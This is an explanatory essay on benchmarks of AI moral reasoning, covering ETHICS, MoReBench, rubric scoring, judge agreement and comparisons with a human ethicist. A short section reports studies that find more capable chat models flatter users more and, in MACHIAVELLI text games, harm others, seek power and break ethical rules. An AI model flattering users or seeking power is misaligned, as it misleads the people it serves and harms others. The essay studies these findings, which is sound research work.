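Across the 26 models, ETHICS as a whole had a correlation of 82.2% with the general score, about the same as that between the SAT and the ACT. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, had a correlation only slightly higher, at 83.2%, even though it was one of the 12 benchmarks used to calculate the general score and ETHICS was not.

The parts of ETHICS varied a good deal more:

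| Part of ETHICS | Correlation with general score, 26 chat models | Correlation with general score, 27 base models |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Virtue | 73.5% | 55.9% |
| Commonsense | 69.3% | 59.6% |
| Justice | 50.9% | 68.2% |
| Deontology | 38.8% | 45.9% |
| Whole test | 82.2% | 70.3% |

(Base models have had the initial training on text but no training as chat assistants.)

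The low deontology figure, 38.8%, is weak evidence that reasoning about duties is a separate skill. With only 26 models, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to about 70%. Even that range is too narrow, because eight of the models are different sizes of one model, Qwen 1.5, and so are not really independent. The justice figure also changes by 17 points between chat and base models, which suggests that the differences between parts of the test are not very stable.

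The whole test correlates with general ability more strongly than any of its parts does. This usually happens when several noisy measures share a common factor, because combining them partly cancels out the noise.

ETHICS is a fairly narrow test, however. Its short stories include the relevant fact, and most have an answer that nearly everyone would accept. The parcel example requires knowledge that people shouldn't keep their neighbours' things. It doesn't require picking out the relevant fact from irrelevant ones, weighing it against anything or recommending what to do. Ren and colleagues therefore classify ETHICS as a test of moral knowledge. Their result is good evidence that this simple kind of moral knowledge comes with general ability, but much weaker evidence about the harder steps.

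### More capable and worse behaved

The same study included two tests of what models tend to do. MACHIAVELLI puts a model in text-based adventure games and records how much it harms others, seeks power and breaks ethical rules. The other measures sycophancy, defined as how often a model repeats the answer the user seems to prefer. Ren and colleagues set up all the scores so that a higher score meant a safer model.

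| Test | Correlation with general score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | −66.8% | −66.8% |

The more capable chat models scored higher on tests of moral knowledge, but they also flattered users more and tended to behave worse in the games. Ren and colleagues call the last two correlations with capability low because making a model more capable doesn't raise its score on those tests. That is reasonable for their purpose, which was to identify safety tests whose scores rise automatically with capability.

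Sycophancy was still predictable from general scores, because scores on the sycophancy test had a strong negative correlation with them. That correlation is about as far from zero as the average correlation between two general benchmarks. Someone who knew only the general scores of two of these models could guess fairly well which was more sycophantic by picking the more capable one. But greater capability did not fix sycophancy, so it was separate in the sense that matters to a developer.

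This pattern plausibly arises because a model has to work out what people want to hear before it can tell them, and a more capable model can do this from smaller hints. If this is right, the same ability to read a person helps a model both to give considerate advice and to flatter, and the model's disposition determines which it does.

The MACHIAVELLI result is weaker. Scores varied little between models, so the ranking depends on small differences. The correlation between general ability and breaking ethical rules was about −53% among chat models but 8% among base models. Chat training may have changed how behaviour in the games relates to general ability, or the ranking may be unstable because the differences are so small.

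Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge may generally rise with capability, while scores on tests of behaviour may not. They warn against relying on this distinction without measuring each test. Developers can train directly against sycophancy, so the figure for these 26 models may not hold for later ones.

### When the format does the work

The format of a moral test's questions can also make its scores rise with general ability. The best-known example is Moral Scenarios, one of the 57 subjects in MMLU. Each question presents two short stories, and the model must choose whether the narrator does something clearly wrong in both, only the first, only the second, or neither.

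Early language models scored close to 25% on it, about what guessing would earn. This seemed to show that they had almost no moral understanding, but critics blamed the answer format. Suppose a model judges a single story correctly 70% of the time. If its mistakes on the two stories are independent, it gets both right only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. A model that is right 90% of the time on single stories gets 81% of the pairs right. The model must also keep the two verdicts apart and match the pair to the correct letter, and a weak model could fail at this even if it judged every story correctly.

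If developers improved only the model's ability to follow complicated instructions, its Moral Scenarios score could rise from near chance to nearly perfect, and the score would correlate strongly with general ability. A tester could check for this by presenting the stories one at a time. If weak models then did almost as well as strong ones, most of the original gap would have come from the format.

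Ren and colleagues give an example of how much the form of a question matters, from a test of social bias called BBQ. Some of its questions leave out the information needed to answer, so the right response is that one can't tell. An invented example is "A student and a pensioner were in the phone shop. Who couldn't use the touchscreen?" Other questions concern the same stereotypes but add a sentence that gives the answer, so they largely test reading comprehension. Scores on the questions with the added sentence had a correlation of 76.8% with general ability, while scores on those without it had a correlation of −37.3%.

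The choice of scoring rule can change the result. When models attach probabilities to their answers, testers can check whether those probabilities are realistic, for instance whether a model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Ren and colleagues compared two common measures of this on the same set of questions. The Brier score, which also rewards a model for getting more answers right, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while the other measure had a correlation of only 20.1%. Someone who saw only the Brier scores might conclude that realistic confidence comes automatically with accuracy, even though the other measure shows only a weak relationship.

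A moral test whose rubric gives points for clear structure and completeness would probably favour generally capable models, whatever the quality of their moral judgement. So a high correlation between moral scores and general ability is a reason to check what the items and scoring reward before concluding anything about moral reasoning.

### How far the correlations reach

It would be equally hasty to treat a low correlation as proof that a test has found something distinctively moral. Ren and colleagues caution that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. Noise is one reason, and a test doesn't have to be completely random for it to matter. Testers call the share of variation in its scores that isn't noise its reliability. If general ability is measured without error, then

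observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability.

Suppose the true correlation between moral reasoning and general ability is 0.8, but the moral test has a reliability of only 0.25. The observed correlation will be about 0.8 × √0.25 = 0.4, which is the threshold below which Ren and colleagues call a correlation low. A more reliable test of the same ability would show a much higher correlation.

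MoralChoice, another moral test, was too easy for most of the models in the study, which scored around 100%. Its correlation of 46.7% with general ability therefore depends on very small differences between models, and doesn't show whether they would differ on harder moral questions.

The range of models matters as well. The 26 chat models run from Qwen 1.5 0.5B, which is tiny, to Mixtral 8x22B, which was among the strongest downloadable models of early 2024. Nobody choosing an adviser for hospital patients would hesitate between those two. The hospital would compare a handful of leading models with similar general scores, and among those the correlation would be weaker. If r is the correlation in the full group and u is the spread of general scores in the smaller group as a fraction of the original spread, the correlation in the smaller group is roughly

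r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²).

For a group only a quarter as spread out, the ETHICS correlation of 0.82 falls to 0.34. A general ranking that is excellent for ruling out weak models may therefore be of little use for choosing between strong ones. By the same arithmetic, weak correlations among leading models, such as those Chiu and colleagues report for *MoReBench*, could be compatible with a strong correlation across models of all sizes.

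Finally, the 26 models came before the reasoning models that developers now train on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. If that training has raised mathematics scores much faster than moral ones, a comparison from early 2024 could not show it. Testing this would require recent models and a moral test on which they still make mistakes.

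## Expert-written rubrics and the missing correlation

*MoReBench* tests reasoning models from 2025 on moral scenarios, and none of them earned full marks. Their moral scores had little or no correlation with their scores on general benchmarks, which is nearly the opposite of the result for ETHICS. This is prominent evidence for a separate moral capability, but its strength depends on how the scores are produced and how much can be inferred from 14 models.

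### How the philosophers wrote the rubrics

Chiu and colleagues recruited 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy, nearly two thirds of whom had doctorates. Their 1,000 scenarios average about 195 words. In 59%, a person wants advice, and in the rest, an AI has to decide what to do. In one scenario, an AI chess tutor notices that an academy's best students have come to depend on its hints, and must decide whether to give fewer of them two weeks before a championship.

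Most scenarios come from existing collections of everyday and AI-safety dilemmas, and others adapt cases from ethics research, news and student debates. Chiu and colleagues also had a language model write longer versions of some scenarios, with conflicting loyalties or a deadline added to make the choice harder.

For each scenario, an expert wrote criteria that most good answers should meet, whichever option they recommend. A second expert reviewed the list and could add to or edit it. This produced 23,018 criteria, an average of 23 per scenario. The published results use only 500 of the scenarios, because Chiu and colleagues are keeping the other half private so that models can't learn the answers in advance.

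### From criteria to a score

A perfect answer should get 100, and an answer with every listed fault and no merits should get 0. The formula printed in *MoReBench* doesn't quite do this, but the following version does, and it matches the scoring rule that Zhu and Lazar describe:

score = 100 × (weights of good points made + sizes of the weights of faults avoided) ÷ (sizes of all the weights added together).

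Here are five of the 20 criteria for the Himalayan scenario, in which Maya, the team's physiologist, offers to watch over Alex. The verdicts are for an invented answer.

| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Verdict | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs at least two competing values | +3 | Met | 3 |
| Considers that the strongest climber's illness may signal danger for others | +3 | Not met | 0 |
| Considers that turning back puts grant funding at risk | +2 | Not met | 0 |
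| States a clear conclusion | +3 | Met | 3 |
| Recommends leaving Alex behind with Maya | −3 | Avoided | 3 |

The answer earns 9 of 14 possible points, a score of 64. If it had also recommended leaving Alex behind, it would have earned 6 points and scored 43.

An empty response would score 21 on these five criteria because it doesn't recommend leaving anyone behind. It would score 12 on the full rubric and about 10 across the whole collection. Scores near the bottom of the scale therefore reflect even less moral reasoning than they seem to.

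### How far to trust the judge

The judge in *MoReBench* is GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. To check it, Chiu and colleagues had two experts independently grade answers from three models to 100 scenarios. They chose one of the two experts' verdicts at random as the standard, which gave 7,176 verdicts to compare with the judge's.

The measure of agreement was macro-F1. The F1 score for "yes" verdicts combines the fraction of the judge's yeses that the expert also marked "yes" with the fraction of the expert's yeses that the judge also marked "yes". Macro-F1 averages this score with the F1 score for "no" verdicts, and 100 means perfect agreement. The judge scored 77.2 and the other human expert scored 74.9, so the judge agrees with an expert about as well as a second expert does. GPT-5 did slightly better, at 77.9, but cost $156 for this check, compared with less than $2 for GPT-oss-120b.

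However, the experts may not have agreed very well. Chiu and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 between the experts and call it excellent. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1.) When two graders say yes about equally often, kappa equals 2 × macro-F1 − 1. The published macro-F1 of 0.749 would then imply a kappa of about 0.50, which is hard to reconcile with the reported 0.75. If 0.50 is right, and yes and no were equally common, the experts disagreed on about one criterion in four.

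Random disagreements like these have little effect on a model's overall score because it averages more than 11,000 verdicts. Consistent errors are more serious. For example, a judge that gave credit whenever an answer mentioned a topic would favour models that cover more topics.

### What the 14 models scored

Chiu and colleagues scored each model's thinking traces and its final answers separately. Lengths are average numbers of characters.

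| Model | Trace score | Trace length | Answer score | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.3 | 3,895 | 73.2 | 4,019 |
| GPT-5 mini | 64.0 | 4,492 | 75.6 | 4,802 |
| GPT-5 nano | 60.9 | 4,983 | 72.3 | 6,014 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50.9 | 1,272 | 65.5 | 2,274 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.1 | 1,898 | 63.4 | 2,069 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.1 | 2,705 | 74.3 | 6,098 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.4 | 2,512 | 75.0 | 6,398 |
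| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 36.6 | 3,373 | 71.7 | 5,246 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 50.8 | 1,272 | 69.9 | 6,213 |
| GPT-oss-20b | 57.7 | 2,338 | 71.7 | 5,071 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 53.0 | 1,458 | 73.9 | 4,571 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 64.5 | 2,228 | 72.9 | 4,218 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69.8 | 3,164 | 77.6 | 5,995 |
| Qwen3 30B | 70.3 | 3,691 | 75.4 | 5,973 |

The experts also sorted the criteria into five dimensions, which gives a rough profile of the models' strengths:

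| Dimension | What it covers | Share of criteria | Met in traces | Met in answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Finding the relevant considerations and assumptions | 38.6% | 52.7% | 68.9% |
| Clear process | Systematic, well-supported reasoning | 13.1% | 53.6% | 72.1% |
| Logical process | Weighing considerations and justifying the trade-offs | 24.2% | 47.9% | 64.9% |
| Helpful outcome | Making the options and next steps clear | 16.1% | 50.1% | 73.0% |
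| Harmless outcome | Avoiding illegal or harmful advice | 7.9% | 81.1% | 85.1% |

The text of *MoReBench* gives lower figures for the traces than its table does, including 41.5% for logical process. The 14 models' figures for logical process in the table average 47.9%, so the table is probably right and the text is probably out of date. Logical process is the weakest dimension in both.

The high marks for harmlessness are weak evidence of moral reasoning. Both harmlessness criteria in Alex's rubric describe faults, so an empty response would meet them. A model can avoid a bad recommendation without having considered and rejected it.

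An answer score of about 72 may be better than it sounds. Chiu and colleagues also collected essays of about 500 words on 30 of the scenarios, which their experts wrote to the standard of a trained philosopher. One group of essays averaged 53 and another, arguing for the opposite conclusions, averaged 55, which suggests that the rubrics don't favour one side. If the essays were on the same scale as the models' answers, every model in the table outscored the philosophers. Length can't fully explain this, since 500 words is around 3,000 characters and the Claude models wrote less. The philosophers probably developed a few considerations properly while the models touched on many, which earns more credit on a rubric with 23 separate points.

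*MoReBench* also reports that larger models did no better than smaller ones from the same family. In the traces, the largest model never came first in its family. Chiu and colleagues suggest that large models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and *Notes on MoReBench*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, lists this as a limitation of rubrics that reward explicit mention. The paper's appendix also reports no advantage for larger models in the final answers, but its table shows the larger Claude and Qwen models ahead of the smaller ones.

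### What 14 models can show

Chiu and colleagues compared the moral scores with AIME 25, LiveCodeBench, Humanity's Last Exam and Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on which of two answers users prefer. They call the correlations negligible for thinking traces (−0.245 to 0.216) and weak for final answers (−0.115 to 0.429).

A correlation of 0.429 from 14 models is a very rough estimate. The usual way to find its margin of error is to convert it to a scale on which the error has a roughly normal distribution:

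z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)) = ½ × ln(1.429 ÷ 0.571) = 0.459.

The standard error on this scale is 1 ÷ √(n − 3), which is 0.302 for 14 models. The 95% interval is 0.459 ± 1.96 × 0.302, or −0.132 to 1.050. Converting both ends back into correlations gives about −0.13 to 0.78.

So the data are compatible with either no relationship or one nearly as strong as that between ETHICS and general ability. The trace correlations are hardly more precise. The highest, 0.216, has an interval of −0.36 to 0.67. With 14 models, a correlation has to be above about 0.53 or below about −0.53 to be statistically significant, so a sample this small would often miss a real relationship of moderate strength.

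But the 0.429 correlation is probably an overestimate, because it is the largest of eight correlations for final answers, and the largest of several noisy estimates is usually too high.

The small sample also limits another check in *MoReBench*. Chiu and colleagues tested whether models that prioritise particular values, such as privacy or care, get higher moral scores. None of the 16 correlations was significant, which fits their aim of not favouring one moral outlook. But the correlation for protection was 0.51, and with so few models, that can't be distinguished from zero.

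Like those for Ren and colleagues' sample, these intervals are too narrow, because the 14 models come from only six families. Family membership accounts for 92% of the variation in trace scores and 90% in answer scores, whereas randomly grouping 14 unrelated models into families of these sizes would explain only about 38%. If we treated each family as a single observation, the interval around the correlation of 0.429 would run from −0.59 to 0.92.

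One model family, Claude, also accounts for nearly two thirds of the variation in answer scores. The two Claude models scored 65.5 and 63.4, while the other 12 models scored between 69.9 and 77.6. The correlations therefore depend heavily on how the two Claude models perform on the general benchmarks.

### Similar models and consistent distortions

All 14 models are fairly capable reasoning models released in 2025, so range restriction may be hiding part of the relationship. Reversing the formula for it in the previous section gives an estimate of the correlation R in a more varied group:

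R = r ÷ √(r² + u² × (1 − r²)).

Here r is the correlation in the narrow group, and u is again that group's spread as a fraction of the wider group's. If the 14 models were half as spread out as a wider group, a correlation of 0.429 would correspond to 0.69 in the wider group. If they were a quarter as spread out, it would correspond to 0.88. But the correction can't make a zero or negative correlation positive, so range restriction alone doesn't explain the results for thinking traces.

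Measurement error is another possible explanation. If general scores contain random error too, the earlier formula for it becomes

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of moral test × reliability of general test).

We can estimate the moral test's reliability by comparing two parts of it. Across the 14 models, answer scores on the adviser scenarios correlate at 0.95 with those on the agent scenarios, or 0.86 without the two Claude models. Random error is therefore too small to obscure a strong relationship.

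A consistent test can still measure the wrong thing. A model that habitually writes short answers does so in both adviser and agent scenarios. This makes its scores more consistent across the two, so the test looks more reliable even though the scores are a worse guide to moral reasoning.

The same formula shows how much this could lower the observed correlation. Suppose the true correlation between moral reasoning and general ability is 0.8 across models of all kinds. Among models half as spread out, it falls to 0.55. If only 40% of the variation in moral scores reflects moral reasoning, and the rest reflects habits of presentation unrelated to general ability, the observed correlation will be about 0.55 × √0.4 = 0.35. These inputs are invented, but the published data give two reasons to take the problem seriously.

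### A length penalty that mostly measures length

A longer answer has more chances to meet criteria. Chiu and colleagues therefore report a second score, MoReBench-Hard, which multiplies a model's ordinary score by 1,000 and divides it by the average length of its answers in characters. They also argue that people facing moral dilemmas have limited time, so models should be efficient as well as thorough.

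Dividing by length penalises long answers far too heavily. GPT-5's answer score of 73.2 becomes 18.2, while Claude Sonnet 4's 63.4 becomes 30.6, because Claude's answers are about half as long. A model that doubled the length of its answers would have to double its score to keep the same adjusted score, which is impossible if it already meets 60% of the criteria.

The Hard score therefore ranks the models mostly by brevity. The rank correlation between the two is 0.87 for traces and 0.99 for final answers. The penalty even favors replies that barely answer the question. A model that replied only "Turn back." to the Himalayan scenario would state a clear conclusion and avoid both listed faults, earning 9 of 51 points, or 17.6%. Because the reply is ten characters long, its Hard score would be about 1,760.

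Half of the reported correlations use this Hard score. We learn very little about moral reasoning from the fact that a model's brevity doesn't predict its results in mathematics.

Length seems to affect the ordinary answer scores less than one might expect. The Claude models wrote the shortest answers and got the lowest scores, but among the other 12 models the rank correlation between length and score is only 0.02. Very short answers probably miss points, while extra length beyond about 4,000 characters seems to add little to the score. A fairer adjustment would compare answers of similar length or ask every model for the same number of words.

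### Summaries of reasoning

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.1 on its traces, the lowest of all the models, and 74.3 on its answers, which is above average. The judge probably saw only a summary of the model's reasoning, as usually happens with closed models, since it would be strange for a model to reason badly about hundreds of dilemmas and still answer them well.

The chess tutor scenario shows how this affects a score. One criterion requires a response to mention that students who don't learn to think for themselves may do worse in tournaments. Gemini's summary includes statements that it is analysing the impact on stakeholders and that every perspective is crucial, but no conclusions about any stakeholder. The judge marked the criterion as not met. Chiu and colleagues infer that Gemini missed a commonsense causal link, and suggest that logical skill in science and mathematics competitions may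 not transfer easily to moral cases.

Their example doesn't support that suggestion. In its final answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro met 67.5% of the logical-process criteria, more than GPT-5 (65.2%) and the average model (64.9%). Claude Opus 4.1 shows a similar pattern for helpfulness, meeting 32.3% of the criteria in its traces and 67.4% in its answers. One of its traces includes a reminder to provide a balanced analysis, which is a plan for the answer and probably wasn't meant to help anyone.

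Scale AI, which helped build the test, worries that summaries can make reasoning look better than it was by hiding muddled thinking. Gemini's scores suggest that summaries can also make reasoning look worse. Comparing one company's summaries with another's full traces mixes up how models reason with what their developers choose to publish.

This probably explains much of the disagreement between the two sets of scores. Across the 14 models, trace scores correlate with answer scores at only 0.21, even though both use the same scenarios and rubrics. If trace scores predict so poorly how well the same models answer the same questions, we shouldn't expect them to predict results in mathematics. The correlation rises to 0.47 for the Hard scores, but models that write short traces often also write short answers, and brevity raises the Hard score for both.

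Chiu and colleagues replaced some models' traces with essays by the philosophers. When an essay argued against the option GPT-oss-120b had originally chosen, the model changed its decision 81% of the time, compared with 2% when the essay supported its choice. For DeepSeek R1 the figures were 92% and 10%. So text in the trace can determine the decision. But a model that follows any competent argument it is given would behave the same way, so the experiment doesn't show that models' own traces contain their real reasons.

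The final answers are the better basis for comparing models, since every developer shows them in full. Chiu and colleagues also found that scores on the final answers had the highest correlation with general benchmarks.

### Reasoning from a given theory

In a smaller companion test, *MoReBench-Theory*, the model has to use an assigned moral theory. The test has 150 scenarios, 30 for each of five theories, and its rubrics reward reasoning that follows the assigned theory.

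| Theory | Central idea | Traces | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | Act on principles everyone could act on, and never treat people merely as means | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Benthamite act utilitarianism | Choose the act with the best total consequences for everyone | 64.8 | 76.0 |
| Scanlonian contractualism | Follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject | 62.6 | 73.1 |
| Aristotelian virtue ethics | Act as a person of good character would | 58.0 | 73.5 |
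| Gauthierian contractarianism | Follow rules that self-interested bargainers would agree to | 56.7 | 68.8 |

Chiu and colleagues describe this as partiality towards utilitarian and Kantian reasoning, perhaps because academic writing discusses those theories so often. The differences in trace scores are statistically significant after allowing for differences between models. But each theory has its own scenarios and rubrics, and the significance test doesn't account for some rubrics being harder to satisfy. The verdicts may also be less dependable on the theory test. In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (2026), a smaller judge trained on both sets of rubrics agreed with GPT-5 on 87% of the main test but only 69% of the theory test.

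On the theory test, the largest model's answers scored highest in four of the five model families that include several sizes. Gemini was the exception. GPT-5, for example, scored 79.1, compared with 78.2 for GPT-5 mini and 72.1 for GPT-5 nano. On the main test, the largest model came first in only two of the five families.

Most of the gaps are small, so this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that general ability helps most when someone else has already decided what matters. A model told to use Kant's theory mainly has to read the case and work out what the theory implies, and general training improves both skills.

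### Are the rubrics too demanding?

Zhu and Lazar object to a different part of the argument. They think the rubrics make models look worse at moral reasoning than they are, partly because answers to an open-ended question don't show all of a model's knowledge, and partly because many of the criteria are badly written.

Their evidence for the first point is the rubric-writing experiment in which LLaMA 3.1 8B did so well. The experiment covered seven models, and the judge from *MoReBench* checked whether each human-written criterion appeared in the model's list.

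| Model | Human criteria captured in rubric | Score for open-ended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

This is good evidence that models know most of the considerations the philosophers had in mind, but the check is lenient. The judge only has to find the same underlying point somewhere in a list of 20 or more criteria, and some lists are much longer. In another sample, GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per scenario, compared with the philosophers' 23. General criteria such as "states a clear conclusion" will also match something in almost any rubric.

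The models do worse on a stricter measure. When Zhu and Lazar scored similarity in wording and content numerically, 46.5% of the philosophers' points had no close match in the models' rubrics. They warn that this measure can miss matches between points that share a meaning, so the true figure is probably between the results of the two measures. A useful control would be to compare each human rubric with a model's rubric for a different scenario, which would show how many points generic entries match.

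Zhu and Lazar also found that the models' lists contained more than twice as many unique points as the philosophers' lists, though a longer list isn't necessarily wiser. Nearly half of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. In one scenario, a journalist is deciding whether to write a retrospective about a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. GPT-5.4's list reasonably included consulting an editor and the possibility that the journalist's love of the band might bias them. Only the human rubric included the equally reasonable point that the other members of the band might be blameless.

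The table also shows that the choice of task affects how closely moral scores track general ability. The three frontier models beat the four small ones by 15 points on average on open-ended answers, but by only about 3 points on rubric-writing. This is probably because all the models can easily list considerations, while selecting and organising them in an argument is harder. A test that used only rubric-writing could therefore make a model with 3 billion parameters appear to reason about morality almost as well as Claude Opus 4.6.

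### Rewriting the criteria

Zhu and Lazar also object that some criteria are too specific. Under the instructions for *MoReBench*, a criterion should apply to most good answers, but some clearly don't. Alex's rubric gives two points for conceding that pushing on might show more respect for Maya's advocacy on his behalf. Plenty of sensible advice about altitude sickness would not mention this.

Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 review all 11,450 criteria for the public scenarios and propose a new version of any that broke the rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro then accepted or replaced each proposal. The two models changed 44% of the criteria. For example, one criterion required the answer to explain that refusing medication would leave a therapist with "an unclear path forward". The new version requires the answer to cover the practical implications of declining medication, including its effect on treatment options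 and future care.

The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and every model gained between 16.8 and 20.8 points. In the five models examined more closely, scores on the changed criteria rose from 52–59 to 94–97, while scores on the unchanged criteria stayed in the mid to high 80s.

Zhu and Lazar are right that the original scores shouldn't be read as the percentage of good moral reasoning that a model can do, but 89 isn't necessarily the correct figure either. The rewriting probably raised scores both by removing unfair criteria and by making fair ones easier to meet. For example, the new criterion about medication accepts a vague sentence that the old one would have rejected.

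The models may also have rejected too many of the philosophers' criteria. In a separate check, three language models unanimously judged only 24% of a sample of human-written criteria too specific, well below the 44% that Zhu and Lazar's procedure changed. The judges also preferred criteria written by language models, perhaps because those criteria followed the instructions better, or perhaps only because they resembled what a language model would write. Philosophers could settle this by reviewing a sample of the changes without knowing which version was the original.

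A similar gain for every model barely affects a correlation. If every student gets 18 extra marks, the best students in mathematics are no more or less likely to be the best in ethics. The rewriting does make differences between models harder to detect, because 12 of the 13 now score between 87.5 and 91.8, so close to the maximum that any correlation, high or low, is unreliable.

### Scores for later models

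The *MoReBench* website still listed its leaderboard as "coming soon" in March 2026, so Zhu and Lazar's study is the most useful source of later scores. On the original rubrics, newer and larger models had no clear advantage:

| Model | Original rubrics | Rewritten rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1 | 91.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.6 | 88.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.4 | 84.2 |
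| Qwen 3.5 9B | 72.4 | 89.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 71.4 | 89.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 89.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.7 | 89.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower than its predecessor, and Gemma 3 4B scored within a point of GPT-5.4, even though it is a small model that does far worse on general tests. Range restriction can't explain the second result, because the two models differ so much in general ability. That result supports Chiu and colleagues' conclusion better than their own correlations do.

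Yet the older small models, such as LLaMA 3.1 8B, scored only in the 50s on the same kind of task. Gemma 3 4B is smaller than most of them, so size can't explain their low scores. Zhu and Lazar suggest that moral scores depend partly on how the later stages of training teach a model to select and organise what it has learned. Developers may have trained even small recent models to give thorough, well-structured answers that mention many considerations, and these rubrics reward such answers.

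If so, scores rise until a model has learned to write such answers and then level off at around 70. The remaining differences could reflect moral judgement or stable habits, such as Claude's shorter answers. *MoReBench* can't separate these explanations because its judge checks one criterion at a time. An answer can mention 17 of 23 considerations and still give the most weight to the wrong one, and someone has to read the whole argument to notice.

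## Comparisons with human experts

Some researchers ask people to compare whole answers from a model and a human and judge which are better. Models have done well in these comparisons, even against a professional ethicist. They did worse in an experiment where they had to pick out the relevant facts themselves.

### Readers who prefer the model

*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* was an early study of this kind. A computer passes a moral Turing test if people can't tell its moral answers from a human's, and it passes a comparative version if people think its answers are at least as good. Aharoni and colleagues took ten descriptions of bad behaviour, ranging from armed robbery to wearing a T-shirt at a funeral, and asked philosophy students and GPT-4 to explain why each was or wasn't wrong. They used the students' best answers but GPT-4's first ones.

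The 286 American participants first compared ten pairs of answers without knowing that a computer had written any of them. On average, they judged GPT-4's answer the more intelligent in about three more pairs than the student's, and agreed with it in about two more. They didn't see either source as more compassionate. After the researchers revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair, participants picked it out 71% of the time, so GPT-4 failed the original test, though the earlier ratings meant that it passed the comparative one.

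Students in an introductory course are a fairly low bar. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, set a higher one by using the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes "The Ethicist", an advice column in the *New York Times*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes their two studies:

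| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 501 US adults | 900 people |
| Model | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
| Compared with | Other participants | Appiah |
| Material | Explanations of moral judgements | Advice on 50 dilemmas |
| Model rated higher on | Moral correctness, trustworthiness, thoughtfulness | The same three, and accuracy |
| No clear difference | – | Nuance |

The differences in the first study were small. Readers in both studies could often tell which texts came from the AI.

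Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, also compared a model with Appiah, but included readers who knew more about ethics. Their panel had 17 academics and clergy, 69 business students and 100 people recruited online. The researchers gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example of the style, and used 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release, so that the model couldn't have memorised his answers.

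Readers who rated one answer at a time found the two sources about equally useful, with GPT-4 ahead by 0.11 points on a seven-point scale (95% interval −0.26 to 0.48). When other readers saw both answers and chose between them, the online participants chose GPT-4's advice 59.6% of the time, the experts 55.5% and the business students 51.3%.

The experts' figure is very uncertain because only 11 of them made this choice. Its 95% interval runs from about 34% to 75%, so experts in general might prefer Appiah two times out of three. Still, the experts in the study, who think about ethics professionally, did not find GPT-4's advice obviously inferior.

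### What a preference measures

These ratings measure perceived quality, which can differ from the quality of the reasoning. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes this objection in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*. A reader who skims a dilemma may reject an answer that Appiah reached after long thought, and Marcus sees no reason to trust the average crowd worker's judgement over Appiah's.

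Fluency might make moral advice seem better than it is. Terwiesch, one of the researchers who compared GPT-4 with Appiah, told Scientific American that a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that its advice is good. According to The Decoder, GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah, which could explain part of its advantage. A published reply to Aharoni and colleagues makes a stronger claim in its title, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*.

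Length may matter too. Aharoni and colleagues capped GPT-4's answers at 600 characters, but they averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students' answers. About 70% of participants mentioned length as a difference between the sources, and about the same share mentioned word choice.

Style is hard to remove because some of it carries content. If an adviser writes "I'm so sorry you're going through this", the reader may trust them more even though the argument is no better. But a sentence that clearly sets out what the reader would give up by staying silent is both good style and good moral reasoning. Meincke and colleagues matched the style of their two sources but still say that their readers judged the advice and its delivery together.

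Knowing the source of an answer also affects how people judge it. In a larger experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues found that readers chose GPT-4's advice over Appiah's 53.7% of the time when they didn't know the sources, but 46.8% when they did. The advice was the same in both conditions.

Other studies measure agreement with human judgements instead. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports an experiment in which two OpenAI models predicted how 940 people would rate 60 situations. The predictions correlated strongly with people's average ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 cases. The models tended to rate good acts too high and bad acts too low. Errors of this kind need not lower the correlation. If people rate three acts 3, 5 and 7 out of 10 and a model predicts 1, 5 and 9, the correlation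 is a perfect 1 even though two of the three predictions are wrong.

Even perfect agreement with people's moral judgments wouldn't show that a model reasons well. Kilov and colleagues compare such a model to a program that predicts exactly how people answer mathematics questions. The program would reproduce people's mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. Agreement with experts is a better standard, but it assumes the experts are right. Zhu and Lazar's comparison with philosophers' rubrics uses a version of this standard.

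### One set of models, two sets of cases

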